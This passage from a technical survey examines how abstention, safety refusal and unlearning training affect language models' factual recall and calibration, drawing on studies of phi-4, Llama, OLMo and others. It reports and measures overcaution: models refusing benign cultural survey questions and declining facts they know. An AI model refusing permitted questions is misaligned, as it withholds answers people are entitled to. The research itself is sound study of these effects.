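If training on unknown facts can damage recall, a developer might instead train the model to abstain when it lacks an answer. To do this, the developer has to find out which questions the model can answer correctly, which is difficult. If the training data wrongly marks some of those questions as ones the model can't answer, the model also stops answering questions it would have got right.

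### The phi-4 recipe

Microsoft released phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in December 2024. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say they used pretraining to give the model as much information as possible and later stages to teach it the limits of its knowledge. Without that later training, phi-4 almost never said it did not know. For example, when asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible answer.

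The team started with trivia questions, such as those in TriviaQA, and ran phi-4 several times on each to estimate how likely it was to answer correctly. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a reply admitting ignorance, and an unanswerable version of the question with a reply admitting ignorance of that too. It made questions unanswerable by swapping a name, date or place for another that sounded just as serious. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become a question about an unknown Edgar Greenwood.

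For SFT, the team paired each question with the correct answer if phi-4 usually got it right, and with an admission of ignorance if phi-4 usually got it wrong or the question was unanswerable. They then built preference pairs for DPO. If phi-4 sometimes answered a question correctly, they preferred the correct answer to an admission of ignorance, and if it sometimes answered wrongly, they preferred an admission of ignorance to the wrong answer.

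Many questions meet both conditions, and for these DPO ranks the correct answer first, abstaining second and the wrong answer last. SFT allows only one reply per question, so it trains phi-4 to say it does not know a fact that it recalls in three tries out of ten, while DPO still rewards the correct answer.

The DPO stages needed little of this data. Together with safety examples, it made up 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs in the first round and 44,000 of about 842,000 in the second.

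### What phi-4 gave up on SimpleQA

Abdin and colleagues chart phi-4's SimpleQA results over the course of tuning. According to *phi 4*, an unofficial summary of the report, the base model abstained on 3.2% of the questions and got 90% wrong, while the final model abstained on 81.1% and got 15.8% wrong. A second unofficial summary, also titled *Phi-4 Technical Report*, gives the same final figures. The other columns in this table follow by arithmetic:

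| phi-4 on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy when attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 6.9 |
| Final model | 3.1% | 15.8% | 81.1% | 16.4% | 5.2 |

Abdin and colleagues report a final F-score of 3.0, but these shares give an F-score of 5.2. The reported number is probably the share of correct answers. If the intermediate scores are too, phi-4 got 3.7% right after SFT, 2.9% after the first round of DPO and 3.0% at the end. Most of the drop from 6.8% would then have come during SFT.

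The team argues that the F-score is a poor measure for such a weak model, and gives a hypothetical example. Before training, a model answers every question and gets 6% right and 94% wrong, so its F-score is 2 × 6/(100 + 100), or 6.0%. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and abstains on the other 94%, so its F-score is 2 × 3/(100 + 6), or about 5.7% (the report gives 5.6%). The score falls slightly even though the model gives 91 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Before training, the model was right on 3 of the 94 questions it now declines, or 3.2%, just above the F/2 threshold of 3%.

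About five in six of phi-4's remaining answers were still wrong, compared with half of the imaginary model's. Phi-4 kept 46% of its correct answers and 18% of its wrong ones, so it had only roughly learned to tell them apart. This may be because the training questions came from sets like TriviaQA, which are much easier than SimpleQA. Abdin and colleagues also concede that phi-4 sometimes still makes up a biography when asked about a plausible but invented name.

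### Lucky guesses or knowledge

The final phi-4's share of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than the base model's, a difference of about 160 answers on the full SimpleQA. Abdin and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers in their example were lucky guesses. Some of these 160 must have been lucky guesses too, but it is less clear that all of them were.

After tuning, the model abstained on an additional 78% of the questions. If abstention accounts for the whole loss in accuracy, the base model had answered 4.7% of those questions correctly. Guessing alone could produce this rate if the model had a one-in-ten chance on nearly half of those questions and no chance on the rest. But many of SimpleQA's answers are dates too exact to guess, so some of the lost answers were probably facts that the model could recall on some tries. The SFT recipe trains the model to withhold such facts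 by design.

Forgetting could also have contributed, because phi-4 went through SFT on about 8 billion tokens of mathematics, code, conversation and safety data in the same period. Sampling repeatedly and requiring the model to answer would help separate these causes.

The abstention training also makes phi-4 appear to store far fewer facts than its predecessor, phi-3, which has the same number of parameters. Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA and phi-3 scored 7.6, but in pretraining tests on TriviaQA, phi-4's base model was only 0.7 to 1.5 points behind phi-3's. Most of the SimpleQA gap therefore seems to come from how the models respond when they are uncertain.

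### Abstaining on facts the model knows

Researchers need to record what a model knew before training to measure how often the training makes it abstain unnecessarily. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* with Llama-2-7b-chat, an alignment-tuned model that almost never abstained. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. By this standard, the model knew the answers to 45% of the 11,313 test questions.

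The SFT data contained about 79,000 other questions. The training reply to a known question was one of the model's own correct answers, so the model had no new facts to learn. The reply to an unknown question was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

After SFT, the model got 28.6% of the test questions right and 6.0% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 65.4%. It was right on 83% of the questions it attempted. However, it abstained on 43% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten, a loss equal to 19.2% of all the test questions. Those earlier correct answers can hardly have been lucky guesses. Cheng and colleagues call the fall in correct answers a form of alignment tax.

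Even 43% is an underestimate of the problem, because a question counts as unknown even if the model answered it correctly nine times out of ten, and abstaining on it then counts as a success.

The team also tried several alternatives to SFT. For DPO, they first trained the model with SFT on half the data, then sampled its answers to the other half. From these they built preference pairs that ranked a correct answer above abstaining on known questions and abstaining above a wrong answer on unknown ones. PPO used a reward model trained on similar pairs. Best-of-ten sampling generated ten replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

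| Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Wrong answers and abstentions on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking it to abstain if it doesn't know | 37.4% | 29.6% | 33.1% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 25.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 22.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 23.5% |
| SFT, then best-of-ten sampling | 38.4% | 40.6% | 21.0% |

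Compared with SFT alone, DPO raised correct answers by 10.7 points and reduced abstentions on unknown questions by 7.6 points. This recovery suggests that the model could still produce most of the facts it had stopped giving after SFT. DPO was less useful on Natural Questions, whose questions came from a different source. There, correct answers rose by 5.0 points and abstentions on unknown questions fell by 8.4 points. DPO seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general, which helps only if the model can answer most of the extra questions correctly.

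The model declined questions about invented entities much more readily. On one set of these questions, the untuned model abstained 91.7% of the time with the prompt alone, and SFT raised this to 98.0%. A high score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can distinguish the real facts it knows from those it doesn't.

Larger models wrongly abstained less often, on 17.5% of all questions with 13 billion parameters and 10.8% with 70 billion. But they also abstained less overall, and the share of abstentions that fell on known questions did not fall with size. It was about 30% at both smaller sizes and 32% at the largest. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team had to use the last checkpoint because the one with the lowest validation loss tended to decline many questions that the model knew, so validation loss alone is evidently not a safe way to decide when to stop this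 kind of training.

### Why the labels go stale

The labels for what a model knows describe the model before training, but training changes the model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples. The chance of ten correct samples in a row is 0.6%, so the question almost certainly gets an "unknown" label. If tuning raises the share of correct samples to 92%, as in the earlier example with two possible answers, the chance rises to 43%. The model would still be trained to abstain on a question that it now usually gets right.

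Labels can also become outdated in the other direction. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can become less likely to recall a fact during SFT. The old label then trains the model to answer with more confidence than is now warranted.

Sampling noise makes the labels less reliable. A fact that the model recalls 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing a test that requires ten correct answers out of ten. Two facts that the model knows equally well can therefore get opposite labels.

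Cheng and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch by training Llama with labels made for other models. With labels from Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama's correct answers fell to 18.4%, and it declined questions it knew in 27.7% of all cases. With labels from Baichuan2-7B-chat, the figures were 8.9% and 36.4%, which means that Llama declined about four fifths of the questions it knew. These effects arose partly because the other models' datasets contained a higher proportion of admissions of ignorance, but the results still suggest that accurate labels matter a great deal.

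Resampling the model between rounds of training would keep the labels current but would require more computation. For DPO, Cheng and colleagues collected new replies from the model after SFT but kept the original labels of which questions were known and unknown.

### Answering and stating doubt

A model can also give its answer and then say whether it is sure. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters to do this. They asked the base model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. Every training example contained the correct answer, then a question asking whether the model was sure. The reply was "I am sure" if the base model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

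The model therefore also trained on the answers to questions it had got wrong, the kind of data that damaged recall in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. But Zhang and colleagues made only one pass over the data, and most of the damage in that experiment came much later in training.

They scored the models with average precision, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the answers from most to least confident, calculated the accuracy of the list from the top down to each right answer, and averaged the results. If a model gives two right and two wrong answers and is more confident in the right ones, its average precision is 100%. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%.

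On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, R-Tuning improved average precision by less than half a point over ordinary fine-tuning when the test covered the same subject areas as training. With new subject areas, the results were mixed:

| Average precision on new ParaRel subjects | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 78.1% | 74.6% |
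| 13 billion parameters | 64.1% | 77.3% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that R-Tuning was much more accurate on the questions it answered than the other models were on all questions. This comparison favours R-Tuning because its score leaves out the harder questions. Average precision avoids that problem, but neither measure shows how often the model abstains unnecessarily by marking a correct answer as unsure. On three sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuning declined 87% to 99%, while ordinary fine-tuned models declined 1% to 35%, even though their prompts allowed them to decline.

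Another version of the method needs no reference answers to decide what the model knows. It samples ten answers per question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. On new ParaRel subjects, this raised the largest model's average precision to 80.9%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary fine-tuning with confidence measured by agreement among ten answers sampled at test time. Using these labels to decide when to abstain would be a problem, though, because a model that knew 90% of the answers would still learn to express doubt about half the questions.

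### Three-way rewards

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so it doesn't depend on old labels. The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (2025) compares such a binary reward with a three-way one in which abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

Both versions use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of replies to the same question. It makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The effect on abstention can be worked out from groups of eight replies, taking 1 as the reward for a correct answer in both cases:

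| Replies in the group | Abstention's reward minus group average, binary reward | Abstention's reward minus group average, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 correct, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | −0.125 | +0.50 |
| 4 correct, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | −0.50 | −0.25 |

GRPO usually also divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, but this doesn't change their signs.

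With the binary reward, an abstention never scores above average. If every other reply to a question is wrong, training on that question does not make abstaining more likely, and a single correct reply is enough to make it less likely. With the three-way reward, an abstention scores above average whenever wrong replies outnumber correct ones, which is the same 50% threshold as in the AA-Omniscience index.

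*TruthRL* reports the results this calculation predicts. The binary reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved a meaningful amount of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions can undo earlier training to abstain, even if it teaches the model no false facts. With the three-way reward, abstention became more common in groups where the reward favoured it and less common in groups that contained both an abstention and a correct answer.

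Correct replies always score above a mixed group's average, so GRPO also makes them more likely. On training questions that the model only sometimes answers correctly, it can therefore learn to give the right answer more reliably instead of abstaining. On new questions, it has to estimate from its earlier training whether its answer is likely to be right, which is harder and is what factuality benchmarks test.

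### Rewards for stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT reward a model for both its answer and its stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

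If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the last term zero and leaves p². Since p² increases with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, one with a 60% chance of being correct and the other with a 40% chance. Giving the first answer with 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for giving the second with 40% confidence. Claiming certainty in the first answer has an expected reward of only 0.20. A binary reward would also favour the first answer, but would give the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

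*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the form of the penalty matters. Logarithmic loss also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no upper limit. In the same example, an honest first answer would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would receive 0. With the Brier score, an honest answer never has an expected reward below 0, so the model gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong one.

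*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR substantially improved it and kept accuracy high, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. RLCR also outperformed separate classifiers trained to estimate confidence afterwards. The model still answers when it is unsure, so it can express doubt without giving up correct answers. A benchmark like SimpleQA would give it full credit for a correct answer with low confidence.

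### Correct answers lost per error avoided

When phi-4 was trained to abstain, it lost 3.7 correct answers for every 74.2 errors it avoided, or about one for every 20. This training is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than one twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The results for Cheng and colleagues' model give only a minimum for the rate of correct answers lost per error avoided. Before training, the model must have correctly answered nearly all of the 45% of questions it knew, and perhaps others, so it got at most about 55% wrong. After SFT, it got 28.6% of all the test questions right and 6.0% wrong. It therefore lost at least 16.5 points of correct answers and avoided at most 49.0 points of errors, so the rate is at least 0.34. If the untuned model had answered 55% of the questions correctly, the rate would be 0.68.

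A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned to recognise what it knows. On a very hard test, most of a model's answers are wrong, so even abstaining at random avoids many errors for each correct answer lost. The last column gives the rate for random abstention.

| Training and test | Correct answers lost, in points | Errors avoided, in points | Lost per error avoided | If abstaining at random |
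|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4, base to final model, SimpleQA | 3.7 | 74.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cheng and colleagues, SFT, TriviaQA | at least 16.5 | at most 49.0 | at least 0.34 | at least 0.82 |
| The same with Mistral's labels | at least 26.7 | at most 51.6 | at least 0.52 | at least 0.82 |
| The same with Baichuan's labels | at least 36.2 | at most 53.2 | at least 0.68 | at least 0.82 |
| Cheng and colleagues, SFT then DPO, TriviaQA | at least 5.8 | at most 55.0 | at least 0.10 | at least 0.82 |

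By this comparison, phi-4's rate is only about a third better than chance. The model lost few correct answers per error avoided mainly because SimpleQA is difficult, and the base model gave 13 wrong answers for every correct one. Llama lost more correct answers per error avoided after SFT, although it may have been better at choosing when to abstain. Comparing these rates across different benchmarks therefore cannot show which training method is better.

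The DPO limit is loose because Cheng and colleagues' main results combine wrong answers with unnecessary abstentions. DPO recovered many of the correct answers lost in SFT, but the true rate could be well above 0.10.

When a model gives a confidence with each answer, users can decide how many correct answers they are willing to lose to avoid an error. If the confidence is well calibrated, a user who ignores every answer below 20% will lose less than one correct answer for every four errors avoided. A user with more to lose from a mistake can set the cutoff at 80% without retraining the model.

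## Experiments on safety refusal training and other safety methods

Unlike abstention training, safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, including many it could answer. SimpleQA's questions cover harmless topics such as albums and birthdays, so safety training should not change the score unless it also affects how the model answers harmless questions. The model might start refusing them, or the training might disrupt stored facts unrelated to safety.

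### Refusals on sensitive cultural questions

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for unnecessary refusals. The team gave the models 864 questions from two opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and asked for replies on the survey's answer scale. Some prompts told the model to answer as a person of a given nationality.

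The team sorted the questions into three tiers. The 47 benign questions are about topics such as the importance of family, and the 788 moderate ones are about values that safety training rarely targets. The 29 sensitive ones cover subjects that Western developers often treat as risky, including homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the country's average answer, with the distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If the average is 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 is 0.8 away and scores 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

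Models that had been through all their tuning refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The gap of 11.5 points hides wide variation. It was 37.6 points for ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, and close to zero for GPT-5. Zahraei and colleagues also followed several open models through their training, including OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters:

| OLMo 3 32B, sensitive questions | Refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
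|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled after SFT, but the answers the model still gave did not get worse. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning filters the model's output and leaves its underlying knowledge in place, an effect they call the "alignment veto".

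Accuracy on answered questions could also hold steady because the model had started refusing questions it would have got wrong. To check this, the team kept only the cases that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo answered at all four stages. Accuracy on these cases still rose, from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

The base model's figures are a poor starting point. Its developer had not yet trained it to refuse, so many of its "refusals" are probably text that never names a value. Its accuracy of 0.477 is also lower than it would get by always answering with the middle of the scale. That answer would score at least 0.5, because the middle is never more than half the scale away from the average. Some of the later improvement must therefore come from learning to use the scale.

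When a model refused, the team also used the probabilities it gave to each point on the scale to calculate what it would have answered. These calculated answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. But the two averages cover different questions, and the difference disappeared when the team widened the sensitive tier to 222 questions. This suggests that the refused answers were about as good as the others.

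It is less certain that safety training caused the refusals. DPO data usually mixes safety examples with many other kinds, and refusals rose most in OLMo's last stage, even though that stage rewards answers that a program can check. Human reviewers also found a real answer in 27.2% of 500 replies that the automatic judge had labelled as refusals. Correcting for these errors lowered the average gap between sensitive and benign questions across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points, and almost eliminated it for one small Arabic model.

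Model size did not predict the gap (rank correlation 0.17 across 17 tuned models of known size). With so few models, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could still exist. Within the OLMo family, the gap was 25.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 9.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Like SimpleQA's questions, these ask the model for a brief answer from memory, which the researchers can compare with a reference. But the scale gives partial credit, so a cautious guess near the middle scores fairly well. The questions also test a general impression of a society, which a model can pick up from thousands of documents and could keep even if it forgot many names and dates. The study is good evidence that tuned models withhold answers on a narrow group of topics, but it provides almost no evidence about whether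 tuning affects recall of rare facts.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning goes further than refusal training by trying to remove knowledge from a model, such as private details or facts useful for building weapons. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning benchmark based on 200 famous people. The model should forget everything about one person but keep all other facts.

One of the simplest methods is gradient ascent. To make a model forget Stephen King, the researchers have it write several descriptions of him. They calculate the loss on each passage, as in pretraining, but change the weights to raise it, so each step makes the passages less probable. After this training, they ask the model who wrote *The Shining*, which it should no longer answer correctly, and who plays Jack Torrance in the film, which it still should.

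Gradient ascent gives the model no replacement answer to learn, and its loss has no upper limit, so too much training destroys the model. When Jin and colleagues used it to make a model forget 30 people at once, the model began to collapse.

The procedure also can't single out one fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing that fact, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to put an answer after "is". In the paper's test, the model also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly as it unlearned the fact about Paris.

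### The cost in unrelated facts

RWKU includes TriviaQA as a test of unrelated knowledge, so it can show what forgetting one person does to closed-book accuracy. This table gives averages over 100 people, each forgotten separately, for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Facts about the person | Related facts | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 65.7 |
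| Gradient ascent on the model's own text | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.1 | 41.9 | 65.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 64.1 |
| SFT on "I do not know the answer" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 |
| Activation steering | 34.8 | 42.6 | 17.9 | 64.8 |

Negative preference optimisation is a form of DPO that uses rejected texts but no preferred ones. The version of DPO in the table trains the model to prefer made-up descriptions of the person over its own real ones. This version cut the TriviaQA score by more than half, while MMLU fell by only 1.6 points.

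That large loss fits the earlier finding that SFT on unknown facts can damage recall, since an invented fact is always new to the model. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds another cause, which is that invented passages often contradict each other, for instance by placing King's birth in both Beijing and London. In the paper's tests, nearly half of the pairs of invented passages pushed the weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than a tenth of the pairs of true passages.

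Gradient ascent on the model's own text lowered its TriviaQA score by only one point. Scores also fell little when four methods updated only a small set of added weights, ranging from 52.8 to 58.2, but the models then retained most of what the training was meant to remove.

The TriviaQA scores measure word overlap between the reply and the reference answer, so they don't count lost facts directly. Extra words lower the score, and a three-word reply that contains a one-word answer gets 50%. SFT on "I do not know the answer" raised the score from 53.5 to 59.3. This training cannot have taught the model any trivia, so it probably made the replies shorter. Longer or stranger replies may explain part of the drops in score from other methods.

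The smaller Phi-3 Mini showed the same pattern. It scored 15.1 on TriviaQA before unlearning and between 15.0 and 15.4 after every method that changed its weights, even those that removed more than half of its knowledge of the target. Phi-3 scored almost the same as Llama on MMLU, so its low TriviaQA score may reflect the form of its replies more than its knowledge.

Activation steering doesn't change a model's weights, so any accuracy lost while steering can't be due to forgetting. Jin and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity when it was prompted as an expert on the person and as a novice, then used the difference to push it towards the novice state while it answered. Its TriviaQA score fell from 53.5 to 17.9. They tested one steering method at a strength meant to suppress knowledge, and gentler steering for another purpose might reduce accuracy much less.

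### Refusals that spread to related questions

SFT on "I do not know the answer" is the closest of these methods to safety refusal training. It also affected questions about people and works related to the person it targeted. On these, Llama's score fell from 85.3 to 45.6 for direct questions, but only from 95.6 to 86.9 for fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model evidently still had most of the related facts but had stopped giving them in reply to direct questions.

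Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 people and attribute it to refusals that carry over to harmless questions. They divide the accuracy lost on facts the model should keep by the accuracy lost on facts it should forget:

| Accuracy lost on other facts per point of forgetting | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| SFT on refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 |
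| SFT on invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 |

SFT on refusals lowered Llama's accuracy from 92.1% to 74.1% on the facts it was meant to keep. Users would notice such a loss from ordinary safety training. Developers usually include many harmless requests with helpful answers alongside the refusals, which should teach the model when not to refuse, but RWKU's refusal data contained only questions about the target.

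The spread also seems to have been local, because TriviaQA scores didn't fall. Safety refusals might therefore prevent some correct answers about, say, the history of chemical weapons without affecting answers about football, and a benchmark average would barely change.

### Removing documents before pretraining

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. To filter the main part of pretraining, they removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which was 8.4% of the total. For the final phase, they used a lighter filter that ran these documents through a classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless.

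With the lighter filter, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 43.6% to 33.9%, where random guessing would score 25%. MMLU fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, a drop of about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples of questions. Scores on three tests of common sense and reading were about the same or slightly higher. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities.

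None of those tests measures recall of facts without options or context. PIQA covers everyday physics, HellaSwag covers how ordinary scenes continue, and LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage that contains the clues. The filter probably removed some harmless facts, because only 44% to 58% of the documents that the word list flagged in the team's tests were really about the targeted topics. The rest covered other subjects, probably often medicine and biology. Kandpal and colleagues found that recall depends on how many relevant documents a model was trained on, so the filtered model may well be worse at naming the discoverer of a virus.

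There is no similar reason to expect damage to facts about albums or engineering awards. Documents on those subjects mostly stay in the training set, and filtering doesn't change the weights of a finished model. Removing documents therefore looks safer for short-answer accuracy than most unlearning, although nobody has compared the two on a closed-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text but not on harmless text. The method had similarly small effects on the same general tests. There appear to be no closed-book results for alignment-focused pretraining, which adds text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

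### What safety papers test

Most safety papers measure side effects with reasoning problems or multiple-choice exams. A December 2025 study of models that reason in writing, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, is typical. They compared SFT on three safety datasets with a preference method and with reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Safety training | Safety score (AttaQ) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
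|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 57.0% | 67.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Preference method | 0.79 | 53.5% | 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

Safety gains and accuracy losses did not always occur together. SafeChain made the model both less safe and less accurate, while STAR-1 made it safer with no visible loss of accuracy. Small differences in the table mean little, because GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and each year's AIME has 30 problems.

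Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is better than SFT at preserving reasoning skills and "prior knowledge". Their tests can support the claim about reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about prior knowledge, because GPQA lists four options for each question and AIME problems need almost no stored facts. OpenAI's o1-mini did far better than GPT-4o on AIME and far worse on SimpleQA, so a model could keep its AIME score and still have a serious loss of recall.

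Multiple-choice scores can also miss refusals. RWKU calculates its MMLU score from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, not from written replies, so a model could refuse every question in conversation and still keep its score. This may be one reason MMLU changed so little in the unlearning experiments when TriviaQA fell by up to 36 points.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) examines four unlearning methods. For three of them, the general test was TruthfulQA, whose questions were also the material that training was meant to protect. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model kept facts outside that material. The team also wrote harmless questions around keywords from the removed material, such as a cooking question built on "mix" from a passage about bombs. Unlearned models gave useless replies, often gibberish, to as many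 as 75.2% of these questions. The paper also reports a figure of 98.7%, but this comes from questions that a program found by searching for ones the models failed on, so it shows that such failures exist without measuring how common they are.

A multiple-choice test can detect lost facts if it asks about the right ones. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that scores on questions written from particular Wikipedia passages fell by 2.9 to 9.3 points after gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still relies on MMLU to judge what a model retains after losing hazardous knowledge. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses RWKU, which includes TriviaQA as a closed-book test.

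No one seems to have run the most direct experiment on refusal training. It would tune two copies of one model on the same data, but with safety examples included for only one copy, and ask both the same short factual questions. Counting refusals separately from "I don't know" answers would show whether the model could still produce any facts it had stopped giving.

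## Calibration measured before and after tuning

Alignment tuning can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Benchmark accuracy would then stay the same, but users who rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would miss more errors.

An early example is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots confidence against accuracy before and after alignment tuning. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so confidence was the probability the model gave to an answer letter. Confidence matched accuracy closely in the base model and much less closely after tuning.

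Anthropic researchers had seen the same pattern a year earlier in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. Models tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Tuning had evidently preserved most of the information in the base model's confidence.

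### What a temperature can undo

The temperature T controls how extreme a model's probabilities are. It replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible answers, this divides the logarithm of the odds by T, so a temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 50%.

In the earlier example with a KL penalty and β = 0.1, tuning raised a calibrated confidence of 60% to 92%. A temperature of 5.9 brings it back to 60%, and the same temperature works almost as well at other levels of confidence:

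| Confidence before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, with a temperature of 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 99% | 69% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 85% |

The tuning in this example is stronger than the tuning that a temperature of 2.5 would undo. That would correspond to a β of about one third.

Adjusting the temperature can't change which answer is most probable. In the earlier variant where raters slightly preferred the second answer, tuning cut the first from 60% of samples to 36%. A temperature of 5.9 raises the first answer to 47%, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 50% but never above it. The most probable answer is now right for only 40% of the questions, but no temperature can lower the model's confidence in it below 50%.

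The correction also works better for lettered options than for written answers. Suppose a sensible next token has a probability of 0.95, and the other 0.05 is spread evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 2.5, the sensible token's probability falls to about 0.5%, so the model would write gibberish. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, but the example shows why a temperature that suits four options can ruin a written answer. Milder adjustments can still help. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* tests several on question-answering datasets and calls the approach simple yet effective.

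### Six recent models on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the multiple-choice comparison with six open models. The tuned figures in this table come from the normal chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
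| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
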